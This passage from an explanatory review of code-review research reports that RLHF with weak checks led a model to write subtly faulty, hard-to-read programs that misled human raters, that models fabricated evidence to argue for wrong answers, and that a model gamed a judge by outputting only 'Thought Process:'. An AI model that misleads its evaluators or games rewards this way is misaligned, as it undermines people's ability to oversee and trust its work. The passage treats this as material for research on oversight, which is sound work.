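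The faulty programs also became harder to read, with fewer small functions and more tangled loops and conditions. In one pair of wrong programs, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the full tests, but it was structured clearly enough that its raters noticed a missing condition just by reading it. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. Its raters found it hard to follow, so they wrote three tests instead and accepted the program when it passed them.

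These changes fit the training reward. Raters tend to write simple tests, and the model had learned to pass such tests. A program that passes them but fails many others is the subtly wrong type described in the invented example. It is less clear why the programs became harder to read, because nothing in the reward directly favoured tangled code.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (early version online December 2025) that bugs in the training setup may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but they doubt that the Wen study shows how often this happens in ordinary training.

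Their strongest evidence concerns a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer. Each question had two possible answers. Chandna and colleagues found two major problems in the code:

- The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding convincing but had no way to check it.
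- The software cut off the story so early that the model being trained usually lacked the information it needed. According to GPT-4o, which compared full and shortened stories, this was the case for 86% to 88% of the questions.

A model in this position can only guess an answer and argue for it. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

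Chandna and colleagues then corrected the version of the story experiment that used a general reward model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

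This rerun shows that the original result is fragile, but it does not identify the cause. Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking (rising reward with falling accuracy) came entirely from the two missing-information problems. Their control run contradicts this. When they shortened the stories again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have been enough to prevent it. They also did not repeat the human-rater part of the study.

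They did not retrain a model on the programming task, but they object that the software cut both the problem descriptions and the model's programs to 384 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They put the share of descriptions shortened at about 35% in their summary and roughly 30% in their more detailed check. Because of the limit on its output, the model may have learned to write dense programs that people find hard to read.

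According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues answer that Wen et al.'s paper never mentions these choices and that they look more like bugs. The paper does describe its setup as standard practice, and a reader would not expect a reward model that never sees the story.

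The objections are weaker for the programming experiment. The reward came from running tests, so the problem of the missing story did not arise. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model on the full set of tests, and raters wrongly accepted its programs far less often than those of the model trained on two tests. If both versions had the same length limits, as seems likely, those limits alone cannot explain the difference. They could still have made the effect larger, and they could plausibly explain the tangled code. The rise of 18.3 points is therefore reasonable evidence that training on a weak check can make faulty code harder to catch, but it is a poor estimate of the effect's size elsewhere.

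The dispute hardly affects the error rates from before this training, when real raters accepted 29.6% of the faulty programs. These programs came from a model that had only learned to imitate correct solutions, and many failed on the first simple input. The raters could also run the code and earned more for correct verdicts. This is probably why they detected about 70% of the faulty programs, compared with 49% for the Munich students.

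The raters' recognition rate can also be roughly estimated. Chandna and colleagues measured an accuracy of 35% for the published starting model. If 35% of the programs were correct, about 19 of the 31.3 points of wrong verdicts were wrong approvals, and the other 12 were rejections of correct programs. The raters would then have recognised about 65% of the correct programs. The gap between recognition and false acceptance would be about 36 points, close to the 34 points in Munich, although these raters were stricter with all programs. If their recognition rate stayed the same after training, the gap fell to between 14 and 18 points. New ratings collected at that stage would have pushed the model less than half as strongly towards correct code.

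### When correctness makes no difference, style can decide

If raters approve subtly wrong programs as often as correct ones, other qualities they like can determine which programs they approve. Wen and colleagues cite studies that found people approve flawed AI-written answers that sound assertive (Hosking and colleagues), flatter the user's opinions (Sharma and colleagues), or are long-winded (Kabir and colleagues). The study by Kabir and colleagues is the closest to code review because it compares answers to software engineering questions from ChatGPT and from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other.

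A model can pick up such preferences from ratings. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on people's votes from a family of question-and-answer websites. A language model trained on the reward model's scores wrote longer answers of lower quality.

The story experiment illustrates how style persuades. Both models invented evidence for wrong answers, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model made up a passage with economic statistics, and the rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The starting model also tended to contradict itself, for example by defending one answer and then the other, while the trained model argued more consistently. Because of the experiment's problems, these cases are weak evidence about ordinary training, but they show what kind of text convinced real people.

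Complex code seems to mislead reviewers because it is hard to check by reading, whereas an assertive explanation makes checking feel unnecessary. Nothing in the raters' explanations suggests that tangled programs impressed them. They gave up on reading the programs and relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. Their confidence fits this account, since the trained model mainly led them to call faulty programs correct with 75% confidence and less often with 100%.

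This account is based on selected cases and a general comparison of the two models' faulty programs, so complexity may not have caused the wrong approvals. The trained model's programs were harder to read, but they also passed simple tests more often. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving raters either a clear or a tangled version of the same faulty function, with both versions behaving identically on every input.

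When an automatic judge prefers a certain style, a model trained on its approvals can learn to produce that style without any substance. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that served as the judge during training and tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning would follow. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A person would immediately reject such an empty answer. In another case they describe, 43% of a model's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers, although rephrasing does not change whether the reasoning is sound. Human raters might reward wording in the same way, which would be much harder to notice.

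### A later test with weak and strong test suites

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that training on weak tests need not make a model worse at writing correct code. Zhang trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding one for passing the roughly three tests that came with each task and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The training was otherwise the same, and Zhang repeated it five times for each version.

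Weak tests resemble raters with a blind spot, because they accept the same wrong program every time. The training reward was 8.37 points higher with weak tests than with strong ones. On new tasks scored with the strong tests, the model trained on weak tests was only 0.20 points behind the one trained on strong tests, and Zhang's analysis puts the largest plausible gap at 0.75. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have seen an improvement that did not exist.

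The weak tests did reward real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, and confirmed that the program was wrong in about 48% of them. Many of the other cases reflected flaws in the strong tests. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and their share did not grow over the 400 training steps. Training seems to have preserved existing errors without teaching the model to make new ones. In the invented example, the ratio of subtly wrong to correct programs also stays the same, because both earn approval equally often.

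This result fits poorly with the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, where training on two simple tests barely improved correctness but training on all the tests did improve it. The tasks may explain the difference, since three tests reveal a lot about a short function but two easy ones reveal little about a competition problem, which has 34 tests on average. Zhang also warns that larger models or longer training could change the result. Two other small models from different developers showed the same pattern, but all three had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use for everyday programming.

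Zhang's experiment involved no human raters, so it cannot show whether people would find the remaining bugs harder to spot. Even if the two versions wrote the same number of faulty programs, one version's bugs could more often be in places where reviewers seldom look.

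## Tests, checklists, model solutions and second reviewers

In the winter of 2024/25, Strickroth tested three kinds of help for student reviewers in Munich: automatic test results, an uncommented model solution and a checklist. In each round of peer review, he randomly assigned every student one of these or no help. The checklist combined general items, such as whether the code was well formatted, with task-specific items, such as whether the checks of a book's ISBN were correct and covered all cases.

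Unit tests could show whether a program was fully correct in four of the assignments, which received 566 reviews. The last column below is the recognition rate minus the false acceptance rate.

| Help | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 74 (93%) | 29 of 89 (33%) | 26 points |
| Test results | 42 of 43 (98%) | 15 of 39 (38%) | 36 points |
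| Model solution | 85 of 95 (89%) | 36 of 121 (30%) | 19 points |
| Checklist | 34 of 38 (89%) | 30 of 67 (45%) | 34 points |
| All reviews | 230 of 250 (92%) | 110 of 316 (35%) | 27 points |

Students recognised 92% of the correct programs but detected only 35% of the faulty ones. Three years earlier, with different assignments, the figures were 85% and 49%, so the later students accepted a larger share of both correct and faulty programs.

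The differences between the four groups may be due to chance. Strickroth compared the share of correct verdicts in each group and found no significant difference ($p = 0.206$). The same kind of test on only the faulty programs gives a similar result ($p \approx 0.19$). The detection rate was 12 percentage points higher for reviewers with a checklist than for reviewers without help, but with so few reviews, the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost 30 points. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats each review as independent and many students wrote several.

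The groups also reviewed different exercises. Half of the 566 reviews came from an exercise on counting letters. No one received a checklist for that exercise, and it was the only one with full test results. Random assignment makes comparisons within one exercise fair, but Strickroth reports most rates only for all four exercises together. Some of the checklist's apparent advantage may therefore come from differences between the programs reviewed.

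Strickroth still recommends checklists. This is reasonable, because they take little effort and had the highest detection rate, but the experiment does not show that they work. The wording of the items may matter more than having a list. Reviewers told to check whether the checks "cover all cases" still have to think of the cases, which is the hard part. The marking form in Auckland named an input to try, so students did not have to think of one. Longer items are not necessarily better. Strickroth cites a study by Song and colleagues in which longer descriptions in a marking guide lowered students' accuracy.

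### Why students accepted programs that had failed their tests

In the letter-counting exercise, 75 reviewers saw full test results. The published rates are consistent with 35 faulty programs in this group, of which the students accepted 21. Strickroth used the same tests for the gold label, so a student who copied the test result would have made no mistakes.

Strickroth gives three possible explanations: students did not understand the output, did not trust it, or thought the program was good enough. The first seems the least likely to explain most cases. In the Auckland course on AI-written code, beginners who saw a failed test usually found and fixed the small error behind it. But those students needed a working program to get credit, whereas reviewers in Munich lost nothing by accepting a faulty one. Some reviewers may not have read the test results at all.

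### Why model solutions were popular but did not help

In an end-of-term survey about which one kind of help they would choose, ten of 23 students chose the model solution, four the test results and three the checklist, while six could not decide. Seven of the ten said that a model solution made them more certain, and one called reviewing without it "impossible". Yet the reviewers who had a model solution detected the fewest faulty programs. They also took longer than reviewers without help, and their average confidence was no higher.

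They also caught only 7 of 21 programs that would not compile, compared with 26 of 38 in the other three groups combined. This is one of the largest differences in the experiment, but picking it out after seeing the results makes it look more reliable than it is.

Strickroth suggests that a model solution may overload students or draw their attention to the overall structure, which would fit the Collatz results from the earlier course. Comparing two programs is also a difficult way to find a small error, because a correct program can differ from the model solution in many harmless ways, such as names, loop type or the order of steps. The professional developers at Google still disagreed on many patches, even though they had a known correct fix beside each one.

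A few students noticed the problem. One wrote that a model solution "can narrow your perspective". Another preferred checklists because they revealed errors that a reviewer with a model solution would find only by reading very closely. A model solution may still help a reviewer who could not solve the task or made the same mistake as the author, so Strickroth suggests showing it only when both the reviewer's own program and the one under review are wrong.

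### Running the code

The largest difference in the Munich data is between reviewers who downloaded the program and those who didn't, and it is unrelated to the help that students received. The reviewer had downloaded the program in 35 of the 566 reviews. These reviewers rejected 15 of 21 faulty programs (71%), while the others rejected 95 of 295 (32%). The downloaders also accepted all 14 of the correct programs they reviewed, so they were not just stricter.

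Strickroth calls this analysis exploratory, and it cannot show that downloading caused the improvement. Students chose whether to download, and those who did may have been better programmers or more careful. Some may have downloaded a program to check something they already found odd. Strickroth also doesn't know whether they ran the files, or how many other students ran code copied from the screen. With only 21 faulty programs, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 86%. Comparing reviews by the same student with and without a download would remove some of these doubts, but there may be too few downloads for that.

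A small controlled experiment gives better evidence that seeing a program run helps. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people, 15 of them students, to choose among AI-written Python programs and repair them if necessary. Eight, picked at random, used an editor with live programming, which continuously displays the values of variables beside the code. The other nine used the same editor with a Run button instead. Both groups could run the code, so the experiment measured the benefit of making this effortless.

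One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string. If several pairs were equally common, the program had to return the one that comes first in the alphabet. All five suggested programs were wrong. A typical mistake looks like this, where `counts` holds the number of times each pair occurs:

```python
# Return the most common pair, resolving ties alphabetically
best = None
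for pair in counts:
    if best is None or counts[pair] >= counts[best]:
        best = pair
return best
```

In the string "acacgtgt", both "ac" and "gt" occur twice. The program should return "ac", but `>=` lets the later pair replace the earlier one, so it returns "gt". A reviewer who sees only "gt" has little reason to object, because it is one of the most common pairs, but a reviewer who sees all the counts can spot the tie.

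Three participants with the Run button accepted a program with this kind of error. One never ran the code, and the other two ran only one of the suggestions. One of those two had relied on a code comment stating that ties were resolved alphabetically, although the code below it did not do this. Everyone in the live group noticed the problem, five of them by looking at the intermediate values.

The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of data on dogs. Three participants with the Run button ran out of time before they could decide which suggestions were correct, while nobody in the live group did. Ferdowsi and colleagues report that the difference was not significant on either task ($p = 0.206$ for both). But with only three failures per task, the difference could not have been significant even with all of them in one group. Across both tasks, five of the nine participants with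 the Run button failed at least one, compared with none of the eight in the live group ($p \approx 0.03$). This count was not planned and it mixes two kinds of failure, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

In the letter-pair task, the researchers supplied a string that contained a tie. Without a tie, the live display would have shown nothing wrong. Participants also knew Python well enough to interpret the values, which many end users could not do.

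### Questions that non-programmers can answer

Software can also choose the input and ask the user only about the result. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that proposes tests for the program a user has requested and uses the answers to narrow down the AI-written candidates. Participants who only had to say whether a proposed test was right were significantly more likely than participants without the tool to judge the AI-written code correctly. Those who had to supply the expected output themselves also did better on average, but made more mistakes on edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty list.

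With this method, a user who misjudges a single test no longer sees any correct program, because the tool has discarded them all. Confirming a proposed answer may also be easier than rejecting one. The participants did well with correct tests, but the researchers warn that participants might not have noticed if the tool had proposed a wrong output.

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) avoids showing people any code. Eleven non-programmers labelled database queries for 240 requests written in ordinary English. For each request, the software ran several candidate queries on a small made-up database, and the participants had to pick the correct output. The software searched for a database simple enough for a person to work out the answer, but on which the answer would reveal as much as possible about which candidate was right.

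Such a question would have helped the shop manager with the discount script, who never tried an order of exactly 100 euros. If one candidate program used "more than 100" and another "at least 100", this method would find that they differ at 100 euros and present that case to her. She would probably know at once which result was right. But if every candidate contained the same mistake, their outputs would always agree, and no question could expose it.

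Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, built a website where users can run and edit two AI-written programs before voting for the better one. They argue that people cannot judge code reliably without running it. However, the improvement they report is for AI judges, most of which agreed better with the human votes when given execution results.

### Training reviewers

It is less clear whether training helps, because the courses that tried it did not compare trained reviewers with untrained ones. Students in the 2024/25 Munich course saw one worked example of a review in a lecture and still accepted 65% of the faulty programs.

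*Using Peer Review to Teach Software Testing* (Smith, Tessler and colleagues, 2012) describes a more demanding approach from an honours course in Texas. Students worked in pairs and tested the programs of four other teams. They received the programs only as bytecode, a compiled form that people can hardly read, with the names scrambled, so they had to run tests instead of skimming the code. The reviews and related work counted for half of the grade on two assignments, and both other students and the teaching staff graded each review.

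Smith and colleagues did not use a control group because they thought it would be unfair to the students left out. In the surveys used to evaluate the course, students reported more confidence about testing after the two assignments, but their confidence had already started to rise one assignment earlier, before any peer testing. Greater confidence does not necessarily mean better testing, and the surveys cannot show how many errors the students found.

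*Peer Evaluations* (2024) describes a course at Emory University in which students graded large numbers of their classmates' faulty programs. Each grader saw the task, the faulty program, a correct answer and a marking guide. Because graders were given only programs already known to be wrong, they practised finding an error and judging how serious it was. They never had to decide whether a program contained an error, which is the step at which the Munich students usually failed.

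To test training properly, researchers would give a random half of the reviewers practice on programs with planted errors, tell them what they had missed, and then measure everyone on new programs. They would have to report the recognition rate as well as the detection rate, because practice on only faulty programs could teach people to reject more programs. That would raise detection without making them better at telling good code from bad.

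### Three reviewers instead of one

Adding reviewers can make detection worse if the majority decides. Suppose three reviewers judge a program independently, each with the overall Munich rates of 35% for detection and 92% for recognition. A majority rejects a faulty program if at least two of the three object, which happens with probability

$$d^3 + 3d^2(1-d) = 0.35^3 + 3 \times 0.35^2 \times 0.65 \approx 0.28.$$

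The group therefore detects 28% of faulty programs, fewer than one reviewer alone. Majority voting strengthens the majority's tendency, and most of these reviewers tend to accept faulty programs, so a larger group detects even fewer.

The alternative is to reject a program as soon as anyone objects. A faulty program then gets through only if all three reviewers miss the error, so the detection rate is

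$$1-(1-d)^3 = 1-0.65^3 \approx 0.73.$$

But a correct program now needs three approvals, which it gets with probability $0.92^3 \approx 0.78$, so the group rejects about 22% of correct programs. The last column below assumes that 44% of the programs are correct, as in the Munich data.

| Rule | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs accepted | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
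| One reviewer | 35% | 92% | 53% |
| Majority of three | 28% | 98% | 52% |
| Majority of five | 24% | over 99% | 51% |
| Any objection among three | 73% | 78% | 69% |
| Any objection among five | 88% | 66% | 82% |

Which rule is better depends on what happens to rejected programs. If an expert checks them, wrongly rejecting a correct program takes only a little of the expert's time. Out of 100 programs, three reviewers would send the expert about 41 faulty and 10 correct ones, and would accept about 15 faulty ones. If nobody checks and a model learns from the verdicts, wrong rejections also enter the training signal. Three reviewers would still give a much clearer signal than one, because the gap between recognition and false acceptance would grow from 27 points to 50.

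These gains depend on reviewers making mistakes independently, but the Munich students and the crowd workers sometimes made the same mistakes. For example, no reviewer mentioned the reversed sort order.

In an invented example, half of the faulty programs contain an obvious error, which each reviewer detects 65% of the time, and the other half contain an obscure one, which each reviewer detects 5% of the time. The average detection rate is still 35%. If one objection is enough to reject a program, three reviewers detect 96% of the obvious errors but only 14% of the obscure ones. That is 55% overall, instead of the 73% expected if all the errors were equally easy to detect. A majority vote detects 36%, slightly more than one reviewer, but nearly all of these are obvious errors.

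Peer-review data could show how strongly reviewers' mistakes coincide, because many programs receive two reviews. If reviewers in the 2024/25 course missed errors independently, both reviewers would have accepted about 42% of the faulty programs that received two reviews. A higher share would indicate shared blind spots, differences in difficulty between programs, or both. Strickroth does not report the actual share and treats all reviews as independent.

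### Giving some reviewers more weight

Instead of counting every verdict equally, a teacher or developer can try to work out whose verdicts deserve more trust. Bradley, in *Addressing Bias to Improve Reliability in Peer Review of Programming Coursework*, did this for two assignments in a first-year course at Durham with 160 students. Three classmates reviewed each program in the first assignment and four in the second, scoring it on five aspects. He modelled each score as

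$$\text{score} \sim N\!\left(\text{quality}+\text{bias},\ \frac{1}{\text{precision}}\right).$$

The model treats a score as the quality of the work plus the reviewer's usual generosity or harshness (the bias), with some random variation. This variation is smaller for more precise reviewers. The model estimates quality, bias and precision from the pattern of scores and gives imprecise reviewers less weight. When some reviewers confused one student's files with another's, the model estimated their precision to be so low that their scores had almost no effect.

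Correcting for bias reduced the typical distance between a review and the average for the same work from 1.57 to 1.16 points on a scale with 11 or 12 grades. The corrected scores agreed better with one another, but they may not have been closer to the truth, because reviewers who all miss the same bug also agree. Bradley also set the average bias to zero, so the model can identify a student who is more generous than the others but not generosity that they all share, which was a large part of the problem in the Munich courses.

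The Emory course had a similar weakness because it gave graders credit for being close to the median of the other graders' scores, so a student who found an error that everyone else had missed would lose credit. Even so, when independent judges compared the students' combined scores with teaching assistants' scores, they more often found the students' combined scores more accurate. But everyone knew that these programs were faulty, so this result is little evidence of whether students would otherwise have noticed that they were.

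Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, applied weighting to the training of code-writing models. Ten students, from beginners to experts, marked the wrong lines in AI-written programs. Among their first tasks were 19 hidden test questions with known answers, which the system used to estimate each student's accuracy $p_i$. It then combined the verdicts on each line as

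$$P(\text{line is correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\prod_i \left(\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\right)^{v_i}},$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if student $i$ called the line correct and −1 if the student called it wrong. For example, if two students with an accuracy of 60% accept a line and one with an accuracy of 90% rejects it, the probability that it is correct is only 20%. A simple majority would have accepted it.

The formula assumes that each student is equally accurate on correct and wrong lines, but the Munich reviewers, who judged whole programs, accepted 92% of correct ones and rejected only 35% of wrong ones. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of being correct before review, and two such reviewers accept it while a third rejects it. If the formula uses the average of the two rates, 63.5%, as a single accuracy, it gives a 63.5% chance that the program is correct. If it uses the separate rates, each approval multiplies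 the odds by $0.92/0.65 \approx 1.42$ and each objection by $0.08/0.35 \approx 0.23$. The chance is then only 31%, so the single objection should outweigh the two approvals. Hidden test questions could be used to estimate both rates if they included enough correct and wrong code.

Judging line by line can also understate serious errors, because the reward for a program is the share of its lines that the group considers correct. One fatal mistake in a 20-line program still leaves a reward of 95%. Some errors, like the one in the Collatz loop, do not belong to any particular line. After the test questions, the system also kept adjusting each student's weight according to the group's combined verdict, so the only student to notice an error could lose influence.

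Wong and Tan fine-tuned 17 open models on these rewards and tested them on two standard sets of short Python tasks. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose for 8 models on one set and 9 on the other. Across all 17 models, the average gain was about 0.2 percentage points. InCoder-6B gained the most, going from 7.0% on both sets to 8.6% on one and 8.7% on the other, while several models got slightly worse. Even these small gains cannot be credited to the weighting, because Wong and Tan did not train any models on unweighted votes for comparison and do not report how often the combined verdicts were right.

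## AI critics as help for human reviewers

A language model can read a program and list possible errors before a person gives a verdict. Unlike a checklist, this AI critic comments on the specific program. But some of its comments describe errors that don't exist, and the reviewer has to identify those. OpenAI tried this with the paid contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code. It found far more planted bugs than the contractors did. But when the researchers checked contractors' verdicts against tests, they found that critiques from an early critic had not significantly improved the contractors' accuracy.

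### How OpenAI built CriticGPT

To train a critic, someone has to judge which critiques are good. This is difficult if nobody knows where the bugs are, because a critique can sound convincing and still miss the main error. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function should return a list of `n` empty lists, and the contractor changed a single line:

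```python
return [[] for _ in range(n)]   # before
return [[]] * n                 # after
```

For `n = 3`, both versions return `[[], [], []]`. But the second version puts the same list in all three places, so if a program later adds 5 to the first list, the 5 appears in the other two as well.

The training had four steps, and a search followed whenever the finished critic reviewed a program:

1. A contractor planted a bug and described it as if reporting it in a code review. An existing critic had to miss the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not enforce this strictly.
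2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the faulty code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The form asked whether each critique named the planted bug, missed a severe problem or contained a "fake problem", and how good it was overall.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic so that its critiques earned higher predicted ratings.
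5. For each new program, the search generated 28 critiques and picked one.

The search exists because long critiques are more likely to name the real bug but also more likely to invent one. It repeatedly makes the critic quote another passage and comment on it, keeps the best attempts, and finally picks the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages with comments}.$$

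Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0, one with five comments scores 0.4, and each comment adds $\lambda$ to the score. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the short critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the long one ranks higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. The developer can therefore adjust $\lambda$ to get more real findings or fewer invented ones without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

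One of CriticGPT's reviews contains both useful and doubtful comments. The function under review should open only files inside the folder "/safedir", and it checks whether a file's full path begins with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-private", would also pass the check. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task did not require anything else.

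### What the contractors and the critics caught

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, so they were more skilled than most non-expert reviewers. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, far longer than the few minutes the Munich students needed per review.

In a study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors working without AI help named only about a quarter of the planted bugs, while the AI critics named roughly three quarters or more. These shares are read from a chart because the paper doesn't print the numbers. Contractors who started from a critique by CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. The researchers attribute the unaided contractors' low share mainly to their short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries,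 and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

That quarter is not a detection rate, because a contractor who rejected a program for some other fault would still have missed the planted bug. The planted bugs also favoured CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on such bugs and had learned not to report types of error that were rare among them.

For a second comparison, the researchers used natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. These were less severe and easier for people to find, because the researchers took them from answers in which an earlier rater had already pointed out a clear problem. The set therefore left out natural bugs that raters had overlooked, which are the ones they most need help finding.

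On the natural bugs, contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's in 62.8% of comparisons (a 95% range would be about 58% to 67%). They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons. Both figures round to 63%, which explains why the paper's summary reports a 63% preference over people while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports a 63% preference over ChatGPT. Critiques written by a contractor with CriticGPT's help were preferred to those by an unaided contractor 60.4% of the time.

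Critiques written by people alone contained far fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than either model's. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call its rate "quite high". Critiques by contractors who worked with CriticGPT fell between those of people alone and those of the models. These contractors often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added their own. As a result, they removed some false comments but found few bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

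OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic did find errors that raters had missed, but comparing the two percentages does not fairly measure how much it helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Most of these tasks did not involve code, and some contractors may have accepted problems that CriticGPT invented.

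### Whether reviewers give better verdicts

McAleese and colleagues separately tested whether critiques help people judge code correctly. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one of which passed all the tests while the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers needed many attempts to get solutions that people found hard to tell apart, and the critic could not find the bugs in them either. They used an early critic without the search, so the result is weak evidence about stronger critics.

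*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested professional developers in a more ordinary review. The researchers planted 48 issues in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers worked unaided in a third of the reviews, started from a GPT-4 review in another third, and started from a list of every planted issue in the rest. The researchers presented this list as automatically generated.

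The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 reported and concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found more low-severity issues than unaided developers did, but not more high-severity ones. Even the complete list saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit for finding bugs, because only about 14 of the planted issues were functional defects. The others were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

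Code-review tools have improved since then. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their newer reviewer at OpenAI can search the whole code base and run programs, and it reports fewer problems so that developers will trust the ones it does report. They consider a comment worth showing if this value is positive:

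$$P(\text{right})\times\text{cost saved}-\text{cost of checking}-P(\text{wrong})\times\text{cost of a false alarm}.$$

For non-experts, the time needed to check a comment matters most. Suppose a missed bug would waste an hour and a false alarm wastes ten minutes on top of the checking. If an experienced developer can check a comment in ten minutes, it is worth showing when it has at least a 29% chance of being right. For a beginner who needs half an hour, the chance would have to be at least 57%. A critic for beginners should therefore make fewer doubtful comments, or make its comments easier to check, perhaps by giving an input that makes the program fail.

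Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments from OpenAI's new AI reviewer. They also report that fewer approved changes needed later repairs, but give no figure. Both results come from OpenAI's own account of its product. The 2026 paper *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* is more cautious. It cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automatic comments, but some comments were wrong or irrelevant and the changes took longer to complete on average.

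*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers mostly preferred getting an AI review at the start to asking for help as needed. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. These workplace results do not measure how many faulty programs a reviewer accepts with and without an AI critic.

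### Following a wrong comment, or trusting a silent critic

OpenAI acknowledged when it announced CriticGPT that contractors sometimes gave wrong ratings after reading about problems the AI had invented. A later experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), shows that a poor explanation can make programmers both less accurate and more confident. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and asked whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function was.

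One task was again to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. A wrong assertion compared the result with all matching elements of the first list, including duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1].

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations of what the assertions meant did not help overall. Poor explanations cut the odds of a right verdict by 42% compared with accurate ones, so someone who would be right 65% of the time with an accurate explanation would be right only about 52% of the time with a poor one. Yet poor explanations raised average confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.25.

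Unlike a critic's comments, these explanations did not point out errors, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about critics. It suggests that people may not notice when the text beside code misdescribes it. In the letter-pair task, one participant likewise trusted a code comment about ties that the program did not follow.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a better balance of benefit and harm in legal work. Reviewers with AI help followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers had judged correctly, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. The AI was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement they checked, so a critic that is no more accurate than its reviewers can't be expected to help as much.

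Reviewers may also read less carefully when a critic finds nothing. Let $c$ be the share of faulty programs in which the critic names a real error, $h$ the share of those that the reviewer then rejects, and $s$ the share of the other faulty programs that she rejects. Her detection rate is

$$c\,h+(1-c)\,s.$$

In an invented example, a reviewer without help detects 50% of faulty programs, and she rejects 90% of those in which the critic names a real error. Her result then depends on how carefully she reads the rest:

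| | She still detects 50% of the rest | She detects only 20% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Critic finds errors in 70% of faulty programs | 78% | 69% |
| Critic finds errors in 30% of faulty programs | 62% | 41% |

If a reviewer checks less carefully because she has an AI critic, a good critic still helps her, but a weak one leaves her worse off than she was alone. Trębacz and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance "a serious risk". Their AI reviewer comments on only 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's programming agent Codex, so developers see no comment on the rest. A researcher could measure over-reliance by showing some reviewers a faulty program with the message "no problems found" and others the program alone.

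### How AI judges err on their own

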